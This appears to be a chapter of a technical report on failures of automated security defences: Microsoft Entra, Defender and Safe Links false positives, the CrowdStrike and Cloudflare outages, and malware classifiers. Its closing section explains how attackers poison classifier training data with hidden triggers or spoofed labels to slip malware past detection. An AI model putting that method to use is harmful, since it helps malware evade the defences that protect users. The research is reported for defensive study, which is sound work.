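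However, invalidating the tokens also generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, the part of the service that estimates whether an account has been compromised. The alerts indicated that the users' credentials might have leaked, and Entra raised the accounts' risk level. Many organisations had set Entra to block accounts it rated as risky, so it locked out people whose passwords nobody had stolen. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

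It made sense for Microsoft to cancel tokens it had stored in the wrong place, and for the blocking policy to lock accounts whose credentials were reported as leaked. The fault was in the software between those two steps, which reported the precautionary cancellations as leaked credentials. The blocking policy received only those reports. No model had misjudged evidence of theft, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the lockouts.

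One of the people locked out traced the cause in the audit log and described it in the Office 365 for IT Pros article. An application called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in the organisation's directory at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, and at 05:01 it changed the date from which that person's account tokens were valid. MACE, the Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange, is a system that distributes notices of leaked credentials.

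Because of that timing, many administrators blamed the new application. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* did too, although it also mentions the logging error. The two explanations can both be true. The audit log shows MACE changing the token date, which invalidates tokens. Microsoft probably used the application for its clean-up, and this also produced the leaked-credential alerts because MACE is designed to distribute them.

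Customers had to work out much of this themselves. One customer's service health dashboard showed nothing about Entra. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reports that another administrator was told of a regional outage, though nobody had reported or logged one. A Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed to TechRadar that the company had generated the alerts by mistake.

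### Conflicting dates and a missing count

Microsoft's statement says the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. That cannot be right for every customer, because the audit log records the change on Saturday, and on Saturday evening Vumetric's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) reported the lockouts. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the start to the evening of Friday 18 April. This agrees with the log, because 05:00 UTC on Saturday was 10 pm on Friday on the American west coast. Microsoft most likely gave the correct hours but the wrong day.

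A wrong date in a notice like this can do harm. If a SOC received hundreds of leaked-credential alerts and used Microsoft's window to decide which to discard, it would keep investigating Saturday's false alarms and might close a genuine alert that arrived early on Sunday.

Microsoft described the logged tokens as belonging to "a small percentage of users" and did not say how many accounts were locked. The only hints of scale are Reddit posts. In an article republished by Wancore, one administrator says that about a third of their company's accounts were locked, and a security provider says it received more than 20,000 notifications from Microsoft overnight, covering different customers. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that its author found one blocked account. The total cannot be estimated from these figures, because administrators with no trouble had no reason to post and one account may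 produce several notifications.

Administrators had some reason to doubt the alerts. The locked accounts showed no suspicious sign-ins, had multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and did not appear in Have I Been Pwned, a public service that collects data from known breaches. This last point was the weakest evidence, because a new leak would not be listed there yet. Better evidence was that people with little in common, and with passwords they used nowhere else, had all gone from no risk to high risk within hours.

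### Defender: two root certificates labelled as a trojan

Defender is the antivirus software built into Windows. On 30 April 2026, an update added a detection signature named Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha. A trojan is malware disguised as something harmless, but Notebookcheck reports that this signature instead matched the cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of two DigiCert certificates found on almost every Windows computer. DigiCert is an American company that issues digital certificates.

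This was plain signature detection, and the signature was wrong. Since nearly every Windows computer has these certificates, a trial on a few ordinary machines should have exposed the mistake. A faulty CrowdStrike detection update did worse damage in 2024, when it crashed computers.

A root certificate is the starting point for a chain of trust. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate that ties the bank's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority such as DigiCert has signed that certificate, usually with an intermediate certificate that it signed with its root certificate. The browser checks each signature back to the root. No higher authority signs the root, so the computer trusts it only because it is on a list that comes with the operating system or the browser. Windows checks the publisher of a program in much the same way.

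If a root disappears from the list, every chain that ends there fails. The bank's certificate is still valid, but the computer can no longer verify it. An enormous number of certificates can depend on one root, so removing it can break programs unrelated to each other or to the supposed trojan. Appdated (2026) lists browser warnings, programs that will not start, and faults in automatic updates among the possible effects. In *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team identified the two certificates as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4. It warned of disruption to encrypted connections and software signature checks.

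Losing a root certificate can even make a system less secure. Microsoft's *Trust DigiCert Global Root G2 certificate authority*, a notice about a different DigiCert root, warns that mail software without that root may refuse to send messages to Exchange Online, or may send them unencrypted if its settings allow. The notice exempts Windows computers that use the default updater for trusted certificates. That updater may have limited the damage from Defender's mistake, though a computer that still had the faulty signature could have removed the certificates again.

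Nobody has published a count of affected machines. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* says alerts were widespread and Defender removed the certificates "in some cases". The number of alerts would therefore overstate the number of computers that lost certificates.

Sources disagree on the dates here too. Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed*, like most accounts, dates the faulty update, version 1.449.424.0, to 30 April. Appdated gives the same version number but a start date of Sunday 3 May. Many users probably didn't notice the problem until the weekend. Microsoft had released a correction by 4 May, so the faulty entry was in circulation for roughly three or four days.

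Microsoft's reason for writing the entry is less clear. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, reports DigiCert's position that its roots were never compromised and that Microsoft had confirmed an error in its own detection logic. Hanspal adds that a limited number of code-signing certificates had been "misissued" in April and then quickly revoked, in what DigiCert calls a separate event. A code-signing certificate lets its holder sign programs as a known publisher, so a criminal who obtains one can make malware look legitimate.

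The two may be connected, but that is a guess from the timing and the name. In its statement, Microsoft has mentioned only mistaken alerts and a correction to their logic. It would have had good reason to look for malware signed with those certificates, and "Cerdigent" looks like a scrambled "DigiCert". An analyst who meant to list the bad certificates could have listed the roots above them by mistake. Even if that is what happened, the roots were sound, and removing them would have been the wrong response to a few bad certificates further down the chain.

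### Who could undo each action

| Incident | Automatic action | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, February 2026 | Quarantined mail and blocked links | Administrators could release single messages; only Microsoft could correct the rule |
| Entra ID, April 2025 | Blocked sign-in | The user, with a password reset, or an administrator |
| Defender, April–May 2026 | Removed two root certificates | Microsoft, through a corrected update |

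Even the quarantine, nominally the mildest of these actions, could do harm. It destroyed nothing and Microsoft eventually delivered the messages, but an invoice or a bid that arrives a week late may be worthless. People could also fail to notice the quarantine, and so have no chance to reverse it. IBTimes UK points out that the messages did not bounce, so a sender could assume that the mail had arrived while the recipient did not know to look for it.

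The Entra lockouts were harsher but much easier to notice. A writer for Office 365 for IT Pros discovered the problem when Teams would not sign in, and regained access with a self-service password reset. Administrators could also mark an account with "Confirm User Safe", according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*. The reset is better when nobody knows whether an alert is true, because it takes the user only a few minutes and makes the old password useless if it has leaked. "Confirm User Safe" is quicker for an administrator with many locked accounts, but it leaves an intruder with a working password if the administrator has guessed wrong. Releasing a quarantined email carries the same risk of letting a real threat through.

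The fix for Defender came through an update, as the fault had. Hanspal told users that they only had to keep Defender up to date and that it should then restore the certificates automatically. This spares millions of people a repair that few would know how to do, but it works only if each damaged computer can still fetch updates. Patch Day Alert advised administrators to check the certificate store themselves, while Appdated warned against changing it manually because a botched repair could do lasting harm.

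Approval rules for automatic containment often rank actions by severity, so quarantining an email requires less scrutiny than locking an account. These incidents give some reason to also consider how many targets an action affects. Wrongly quarantining one message does little harm, but Microsoft's rule quarantined legitimate mail in many organisations. Their administrators could release individual messages but could not turn off the rule.

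### Google Search links, September 2026

On 2 September 2026 Microsoft's software classified links to Google Search as malicious. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the incident, MO1465962, lasted about seven and a half hours. Safe Links, the Microsoft 365 feature that checks links in email and Teams, blocked the Google links even when users opened them in an outside browser. TechSpot attributes the error to Defender's "endpoint antivirus engine", but Safe Links is part of Defender for Office 365, a separate product from the antivirus.

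Microsoft said only that its threat detection had been "inaccurate", so the fault could have been in a rule or a model. It classed the incident as an advisory, which suggests the impact was limited, but the number of affected users is unknown.

TechSpot describes a growing list of false positives at Microsoft, and IBTimes UK made a similar complaint in February. The list shows that such errors recur, but not how often Microsoft's detectors are wrong or whether they are getting worse. Measuring that would require counts of the links and messages the detectors judged correctly and of the smaller errors that never led to a public notice. Microsoft's errors also attract more press than a small vendor's would because so many offices use its software.

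After the February incident, Microsoft promised to review how it introduces URL rules, and after the September one, how it classifies URL reputation. These may be different parts of the system, so the second incident does not prove that the first review failed.

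## Detection updates that stopped the systems they protected: CrowdStrike 2024 and Cloudflare 2025

Microsoft's faulty DigiCert signature removed certificates but left computers running, whereas a detection update that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. On 18 November 2025, an update to Cloudflare's bot detector caused error pages for about three hours on many of the websites whose traffic the company carries. Both failures came from the delivery of detection data, not from a model misjudging a threat. Each company sent a new file everywhere without first trying it on a few machines, and the software that read the file could not handle it.

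### Why detection data gets less testing than software

CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers, through functional, endurance and stress tests and then Microsoft's certification programme before release. Most new detection rules skip this process. CrowdStrike sends them separately, sometimes several times a day, in "channel files" that existing sensors can read. Cloudflare similarly released new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, but a change to settings or detection data reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

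Vendors release detection updates quickly mainly because of attackers. A rule against a new technique is most useful in the first days, before other defences catch up, and a bot detector becomes less effective as bot operators change their methods. Vendors have also tended to regard data as safer than code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) correctly stresses that a channel file is configuration data, not code. But the data determines which parts of the code run, so a file with an unusual value can send a well-tested program down a path that no test has covered.

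### CrowdStrike: a rule with one field too many

Channel File 291 carried rules for detecting malicious use of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike introduced this kind of detection in February 2024, with version 7.11 of the sensor. The company classes the rules as behavioural heuristics, separate from the machine-learning models that also run in the sensor.

A template built into the sensor defines the fields that a rule may test, and CrowdStrike's engineers write rules that specify what to look for in each field. When there is activity on a named pipe, the sensor gathers information about it into a list of values, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares the list with the rules.

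The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never read a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a non-wildcard criterion for that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

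None of CrowdStrike's several checks caught the mismatch. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, each with a wildcard in the last field. A stress test used a rule written to match any value. The Content Validator, which examines channel files before release, relied on the definition with 21 fields and so accepted a rule that used all 21. The first few sets of rules had also worked on customers' machines. But CrowdStrike's procedures did not require anyone to run each new rule through the interpreter, which would probably have crashed a test machine within minutes.

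### Why Windows crashed and people had to repair it by hand

The interpreter treated whatever lay in memory after the 20th entry as the address of the next value. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that address was invalid. When an ordinary program tries to read an invalid address, Windows closes only that program. But CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole computer.

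Security companies work in the kernel because a driver there can see every program start and every file change, and can block malware before it runs. CrowdStrike's driver also loads early in startup to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. Loading early made the failure much worse, because a crashed machine restarted, loaded the driver, read the same file and crashed again.

CrowdStrike released the bad file at 04:09 UTC and a corrected one 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*. The correction protected computers that had been switched off in the meantime, but it did little for those that crashed before they could download it. IT departments' remote repair tools also need a running operating system, so someone had to start many of the machines in recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was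 encrypted, they had to find the recovery key first.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, including airlines, which cancelled more than 10,000 flights. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Those percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair on 24 July was probably well above 3%.

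Organisations normally guard against breakdowns by keeping a spare. If each of two servers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one day in 10,000. But if both run the same security software and take the same update, a bad file stops both. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they do not use Channel File 291. A company with a mix of operating systems therefore probably kept some machines running. Using a second vendor's product on half the machines would also reduce the risk, but the SOC would then have to manage two products and two sets of false alarms.

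### Cloudflare: a duplicated list of features

Cloudflare's network receives requests for its customers' websites and forwards those that pass its checks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a person rather than an automated program. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model relies on a list of features, the traits of a request used to calculate its score. Cloudflare regenerated the file containing that list every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

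In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Prince (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that built the feature file queried a table's columns without specifying which database to use. Until then, the program's account could see the table in only one place. After the change, it could also see the underlying copy, so the query returned many of the columns more than once. The permissions change was correct and intended to improve security. The fault was in the old query, which had worked only because the account could not see the underlying copy.

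The software that loaded the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Prince's figures are not quite consistent, since he says the file doubled, and twice 60 is only 120. Either the file more than tripled or the 60 features took up more than 60 rows.

Cloudflare was replacing an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, with a new one, and the error affected the two versions differently. The new proxy could not process the error and stopped, so visitors to sites using it received error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore also blocked people, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

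On the old proxy, the defence produced a very large number of false positives, although the model had not classified anyone as a bot. Missing scores became the lowest possible score, and customers' rules acted on that score as intended. Customers would have struggled to distinguish this from a sudden model failure.

### Why engineers suspected an attack

The failure was intermittent because Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change. If a third of the cluster had it, roughly one file in three would be bad. The network received a new file every five minutes, so it could recover completely and then fail again. Internal errors seldom behave like that, but an attacker sending traffic in waves could easily produce the same pattern.

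The theory became more convincing when Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down at about the same time. The company hosts that page outside its own network so that it survives an outage. Staff also knew of a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic, and worried in their internal chat that this was another.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and by 13:37 the engineers were confident that the bot detector's file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide at 14:30. Some services took until 17:06 to recover. It is impossible to tell how much of the two hours before 13:37 the engineers spent on the attack theory, because some of them were also investigating faults in a storage service, which turned out to have the same cause.

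Cloudflare's engineers had made a false-positive error by mistaking an internal fault for an attack. Staff at 3CX had made the opposite mistake, and past experience misled both teams. Cloudflare deals with denial-of-service attacks constantly, so its engineers had more reason than most to suspect one. Checking which files had changed just before each failure might have revealed the cause sooner, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

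### Failing open and failing closed

A defence fails closed if its own breakdown stops the activity it was meant to check, and fails open if that activity carries on unchecked. Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed because it refused traffic it could not score. CrowdStrike's sensor also failed closed, in an extreme way, although nobody had chosen that design. Cloudflare's old proxy failed open or closed depending on each customer's rules, and customers did not know they were making that choice.

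Failing closed makes the service less available, because the defence in effect treats everything as an attack until someone repairs it. Failing open keeps the service running, but every attack during the breakdown can become a false negative. The breakdown can also last a long time, since missed attacks are hard to notice. An attacker who knows a detector fails open has a reason to try to crash it.

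Whether a failed defence should let traffic through or block it depends on what it protects. For most websites, a few hours without bot scores would have meant some unwanted automated traffic, which is much less harmful than having no visitors. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter customers' internal applications, also broke down on 18 November, and people who tried to sign in got an error page. That was inconvenient but right for a login check, because letting everyone in would have been far worse.

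A third option is often to keep using the last version of the data that worked. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages, concludes that the software reading the feature file should have fallen back on a checked set of defaults. Bot detection would then have been slightly out of date. Old data is a poorer substitute when the update contains the only rule against an attack that began that morning, but even then the older rules keep working. CrowdStrike's sensor could have skipped the one rule it could not evaluate and kept applying the others.

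### The remedies and the outage of 5 December 2025

According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report of 6 August 2024, by 27 July the company had added a check, when it builds the sensor, that the number of fields in a template matches the number of inputs. It had also written a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, and planned to have this on customers' machines by 9 August. A stricter Content Validator was due by 19 August. CrowdStrike said it had already made two larger changes. It now released new rules to a small group first and then to successively wider ones, pausing between them to look for crashes or a jump in false positives, and it let customers decide when and where to accept the rules. This is the company's own account, though it also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

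Staged release would have made the biggest difference in July 2024. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines and waited two hours, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have received the new rules two hours late, nearly all of them without harm, because very few organisations face a particular new technique on a particular morning. For the rare one that does, two hours is a long time, because criminal intruders take about half an hour on average to move to a second machine.

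In his November 2025 post, Prince promised stricter checks on the files that Cloudflare generates for itself and more "global kill switches", which can turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. Such a switch caused the next outage less than three weeks later.

On 5 December Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To inspect larger requests for signs of an attack, it began gradually releasing a change that raised the amount of each request its firewall held in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so the engineers turned it off through the system that reaches every server within seconds.

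The switch made the servers skip the test rules, but the code that ran next in the old proxy still tried to read the results of those rules and failed when it found none. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule. The bug had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, when engineers reversed the change.

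Cloudflare acknowledged that it had not finished the work it began after November, and believed that the work would have helped. That seems right, since a gradual release would have exposed the error on the first few servers. The episode also shows a weakness in off switches as a remedy. They are software that people use rarely and usually in a hurry, and switching off a rule for the first time is as untested as CrowdStrike's 21st field was. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on software reliability, defends off switches, arguing that complex systems will always surprise their operators, who then need ways to change a running system.

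The two outages are also hard to blame on old code or a particular programming language. The new proxy is written in Rust, which rules out many common errors, yet it failed worse than the old one in November. In December, only the old proxy failed. In both cases, a programmer had assumed that a piece of data would always be present in the expected form.

On 19 December Cloudflare published its Code Orange plan, with a deadline of the end of March 2026 for the main changes. It had already been releasing software in stages and would now do the same with settings and detection data. In a post of 1 May, Cloudflare (2026) reported that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone releases changes to settings and detection data in stages, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. A server that cannot read a new file keeps the old one. If it has no old one, it fails open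 or closed, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for that product. The company also prepared emergency access to 18 important internal services, because its own security systems had locked engineers out of tools they needed for repairs during the outages. More than 200 employees practised using this access on 7 April.

Cloudflare says that the same feature file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is credible for that fault, which appeared as soon as a server loaded the file. The company says only that its changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases", and it had good reason to keep a faster route for emergencies. But the December change was a response to an emergency, and people under pressure tend to take the fast route.

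### The outages of November 2026

A week of large failures in November 2026 involved the same conflict between speed and testing, on a wider scale. The failures started with Microsoft 365 on 12 November, and within days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the payroll and personnel software company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) takes its title from an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan.

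Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* suggests that the outages came from faulty patches, not from the cyberattacks or rogue AI that many people suspected. It argues that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos now find software flaws so quickly that companies have to install a flood of patches, some of which break things. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, and Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) had already described patching as harder to manage every month. This growth in patching doesn't establish that patches caused these outages.

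The table lists the causes the organisations gave, as collected by TechRadar, including in *Hey, you stuffing cash into your mattress*, and by Hindustan Times in *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

| Organisation | Cause it gave | Security patch involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hidden defect from a fix in July, exposed by heavy load | Unclear |
| FAA | New router that flooded the network with connection signals | No |
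| Workday | Test of a disaster-recovery site that connected to live databases | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Bug in an on-premises system after a software release | Unclear |
| United Airlines | "Technology outage" | Unclear |
| Apple | Internal update | Unclear |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance and security patches | Yes |

Only the NSA's explanation mentions security patches, and nobody has established that AI found the flaws they fixed. The accounts from the FAA and Workday contradict the claim. Apple and JPMorgan Chase blamed software changes, but companies change software for many reasons. At most, the public explanations support the conclusion that changes of various kinds caused most of the failures, which is also true of outages in ordinary weeks.

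A more cautious version of the claim could still be right. If each patch has the same small chance of causing an outage, eight times as many patches should cause about eight times as many outages. That increase would appear over many months, so one bad week cannot confirm it. In a related argument, Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that teams used to test updates and introduce them gradually but no longer have time, because attackers use the same tools to find the flaws.

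Microsoft's outage, the largest of the group, did not follow a rushed release. Executive vice-president Charles Lamanna said the July fix was specific to the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks and ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Its load tests had missed the defect because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which the problem was less severe.

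Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the affected gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, and a separate fault let the failure spread between parts of the network that should have contained it. The outage also disrupted a security product, Microsoft Defender, for some customers.

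In the CrowdStrike outage, each machine crashed independently because it had the same bad file. Microsoft's servers also shared a defect, but each failure made the next one more likely. Staged release works well against a bad file like CrowdStrike's. It is much weaker against a defect that appears only under heavy load, because the early groups can run for weeks without reaching that load.

Recovery was slow for reasons similar to those in the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes five steps for each server, including two restarts. Servers that came back too early failed again under the backlog of traffic. The main disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

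In an Entrepreneur article, Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, advises people to assume at first that such an event is an outage, not an attack. This is a sound starting point because faulty changes are far more common than attacks that take down a whole service. It works less well for a company like Cloudflare, where large attacks are routine, and a SOC that applied it too strictly could dismiss a real attack, as 3CX did.

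Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and separate partitions of gateway capacity. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, citing internal memos seen by Reuters, reports that the company also wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour, after an earlier fix took five to six days. An hour is enough for a staged release to catch a file that crashes every machine that reads it. The July defect took more than three months to appear, so a staged release lasting an hour, or even six days, would have missed it.

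## Malware classifiers trained on poisoned or unrepresentative data

The learned models did not misjudge anything in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, but a malware classifier can fail because of the files it was trained on. This classifier is the model in an antivirus or EDR product that scores files as malicious or benign. Its training files may leave out a kind of legitimate software that customers use, or an attacker may have planted some of them. Attackers can also alter their malware until the classifier passes it, without changing the training data.

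### Where the files and labels come from

Many classifiers check a file before it runs, using features such as its size or number of sections. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores match the files' labels as closely as possible. The algorithm will use any difference between malicious and benign files that helps predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a malware classifier, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Analysts cannot label that many by hand, so companies get many of the files from shared scanning services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file, and use the antivirus engines' verdicts as labels. EMBER, a public dataset covering 1.1 million Windows programs that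 many researchers use, labels a program malicious if at least 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it.

Benign files are hard to collect because legitimate software is so varied. It includes many versions of popular programs, as well as tools that companies wrote only for their own use.

### Near-perfect scores and unfamiliar software

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several classifiers on 184,103 Windows programs. One was MalConv, a neural network that used the first two megabytes of each program's raw bytes instead of hand-chosen features. Another used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, with EMBER's features, which summarise a program's structure and contents.

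Canale compared them by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MalConv reached 0.999993, which means it misordered about seven pairs in a million. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of benign files, it detected 99.92% of the malware.

Canale had excluded one family of benign programs from training. It consisted of 3,634 files built with Microsoft's compiler, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell. Such files are common on Windows computers. MalConv gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999, and its AUC fell to 0.958. At any false-positive limit of 1% or below, it detected no malware. The LightGBM model kept an AUC of 0.9996 and detected 99.2% of the malware.

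The detector had an AUC of 0.958 but found no malware when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of the benign files. AUC averages over all thresholds, while a SOC can use only the strictest ones. The average was high because most of the unfamiliar benign files scored below nearly all the malware. But 18% of them scored at the top of the scale. To stay within the 1% limit, the threshold had to be above most of that group, and no malware scored that high.

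A company would probably leave the threshold unchanged and receive many false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of benign files from familiar build tools and 29.9% from unfamiliar ones. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, precision falls from about 53% to about 0.3%.

The model failed because it had learned to recognise build tools. A compiler adds its own standard code to every program it builds, and Canale's benign training files came from a limited set of open-source build tools, so recognising those tools was almost enough to predict the label. Even a count of how often each byte value occurs separated benign from malicious files with an AUC of 0.990. Canale also tried a version of MalConv that reads whole files, in case the two-megabyte limit was to blame, but its AUC on the unfamiliar programs was 0.947.

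The LightGBM model probably held up because its features leave out much of the fine detail that identifies a compiler. Structural features can still mislead a model, however. In Canale's macOS data, 65% of the malware from the training period was "universal" files, which run on two kinds of processor, while none of the benign files were universal. A model that read only file headers learned this difference and reached an AUC of 0.999 in validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the AUC dropped to 0.54.

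Commercial vendors have far more varied benign files than Canale did, so their products should do better than MalConv did here. Their training data still cannot include a program that a customer's own staff compiled last week.

Even a representative collection goes out of date, a problem called concept drift, partly because malware authors deliberately evade detection. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submit drafts to public scanners and revise them until nothing detects them. Canale measured the effect of drift on BODMAS, a collection that records when each sample first appeared. A LightGBM model trained on three months of data kept an AUC of at least 0.9986 over the following eleven months. However, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.62% of them in the worst month, about six times as many false alarms as intended. Malware from families absent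 from training grew from 1.3% to as much as 18% of a month's malware, and the model caught 70% to 96% of these samples, compared with 97% to 99% of samples from known families.

Monthly retraining kept recall between 96% and 99.5%. But it needs fresh labels, and *Trident* notes that paying experts for them is slow and expensive. Taking files and labels from a shared scanning service is cheaper, but it gives attackers a regular opportunity to contribute to the training data.

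### Data poisoning with a hidden trigger

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning as an attack on a model during its training. Some poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, and some changes how it classifies a few chosen files. In backdoor poisoning, the model learns to misclassify any file that contains a particular pattern, known as the trigger. The taxonomy calls an attack "clean-label" if the attacker supplies training files but cannot choose their labels. Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal is in this position.

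In a 2021 USENIX Security paper, Severi and colleagues demonstrated a clean-label backdoor attack against malware classifiers. The attacker gives harmless programs a chosen combination of feature values and submits them to a scanning service, where antivirus engines correctly label them benign. A classifier trained on thousands of these programs learns to treat the combination as strong evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker then gives malware the same combination to evade detection.

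The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, an explanation method that estimates how far each feature pushed a score towards "malicious" or "benign". An influential feature makes a good trigger, especially if few ordinary files share the chosen value, because the training data then contains little evidence to counter the poisoned files.

In the main experiment, the training set had 600,000 files. The researchers poisoned 6,000 of them, or 1%, with a trigger that used eight of EMBER's 2,351 features. When they added the trigger to malware that a clean LightGBM model had recognised, the poisoned model detected less than 3% of it. A model trained with 1,500 poisoned files still missed more than half. Poisoning changed accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a vendor would probably have found nothing wrong in its usual tests.

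Those results assume that the attacker can set the chosen features freely, which would break many real programs. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could safely change 17 features. With that restriction and the same 1% of poisoned data, the model still detected about 56% of the triggered malware. Even so, only 61% to 66% of the samples the tool successfully altered kept their malicious behaviour. The attacker also had to know which features the victim's classifier used, which vendors don't normally publish.

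Severi and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned files before training. The best filter looked for outliers among the most important features. Against the most damaging attack on LightGBM, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files along with about 11,500 clean ones, and detection of malware carrying the trigger recovered to 99%. The filter found only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned with a stealthier trigger, which the researchers had built from feature combinations that already occur in benign software. But that trigger was much weaker even before filtering, since the model still detected 83% of the malware that carried it.

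The backdoor that was hardest to filter out let only about one in six triggered files through, though that is still useful to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between success and detectability for backdoors in general. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how this trade-off depends on the values chosen for the trigger, separately from the choice of features.

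### Poisoning through the labels

More recent attacks get around the clean-label restriction by tricking the antivirus engines into assigning the wrong label. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) introduced a method called AndroVenom, which places small pieces of known malware in harmless Android apps so that the engines report the apps as malicious. A classifier later trained on those verdicts learns to flag legitimate apps. In the 2026 journal version, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues call this attack label spoofing.

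Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* to make malware look benign as well. Their method relies on the fact that antivirus engines often depend on a short sequence of bytes, while a learned classifier weighs many properties of the whole file. A tiny change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely altering the properties the classifier uses. When the classifier trains on many copies altered this way, it learns the wrong answer for the original file too.

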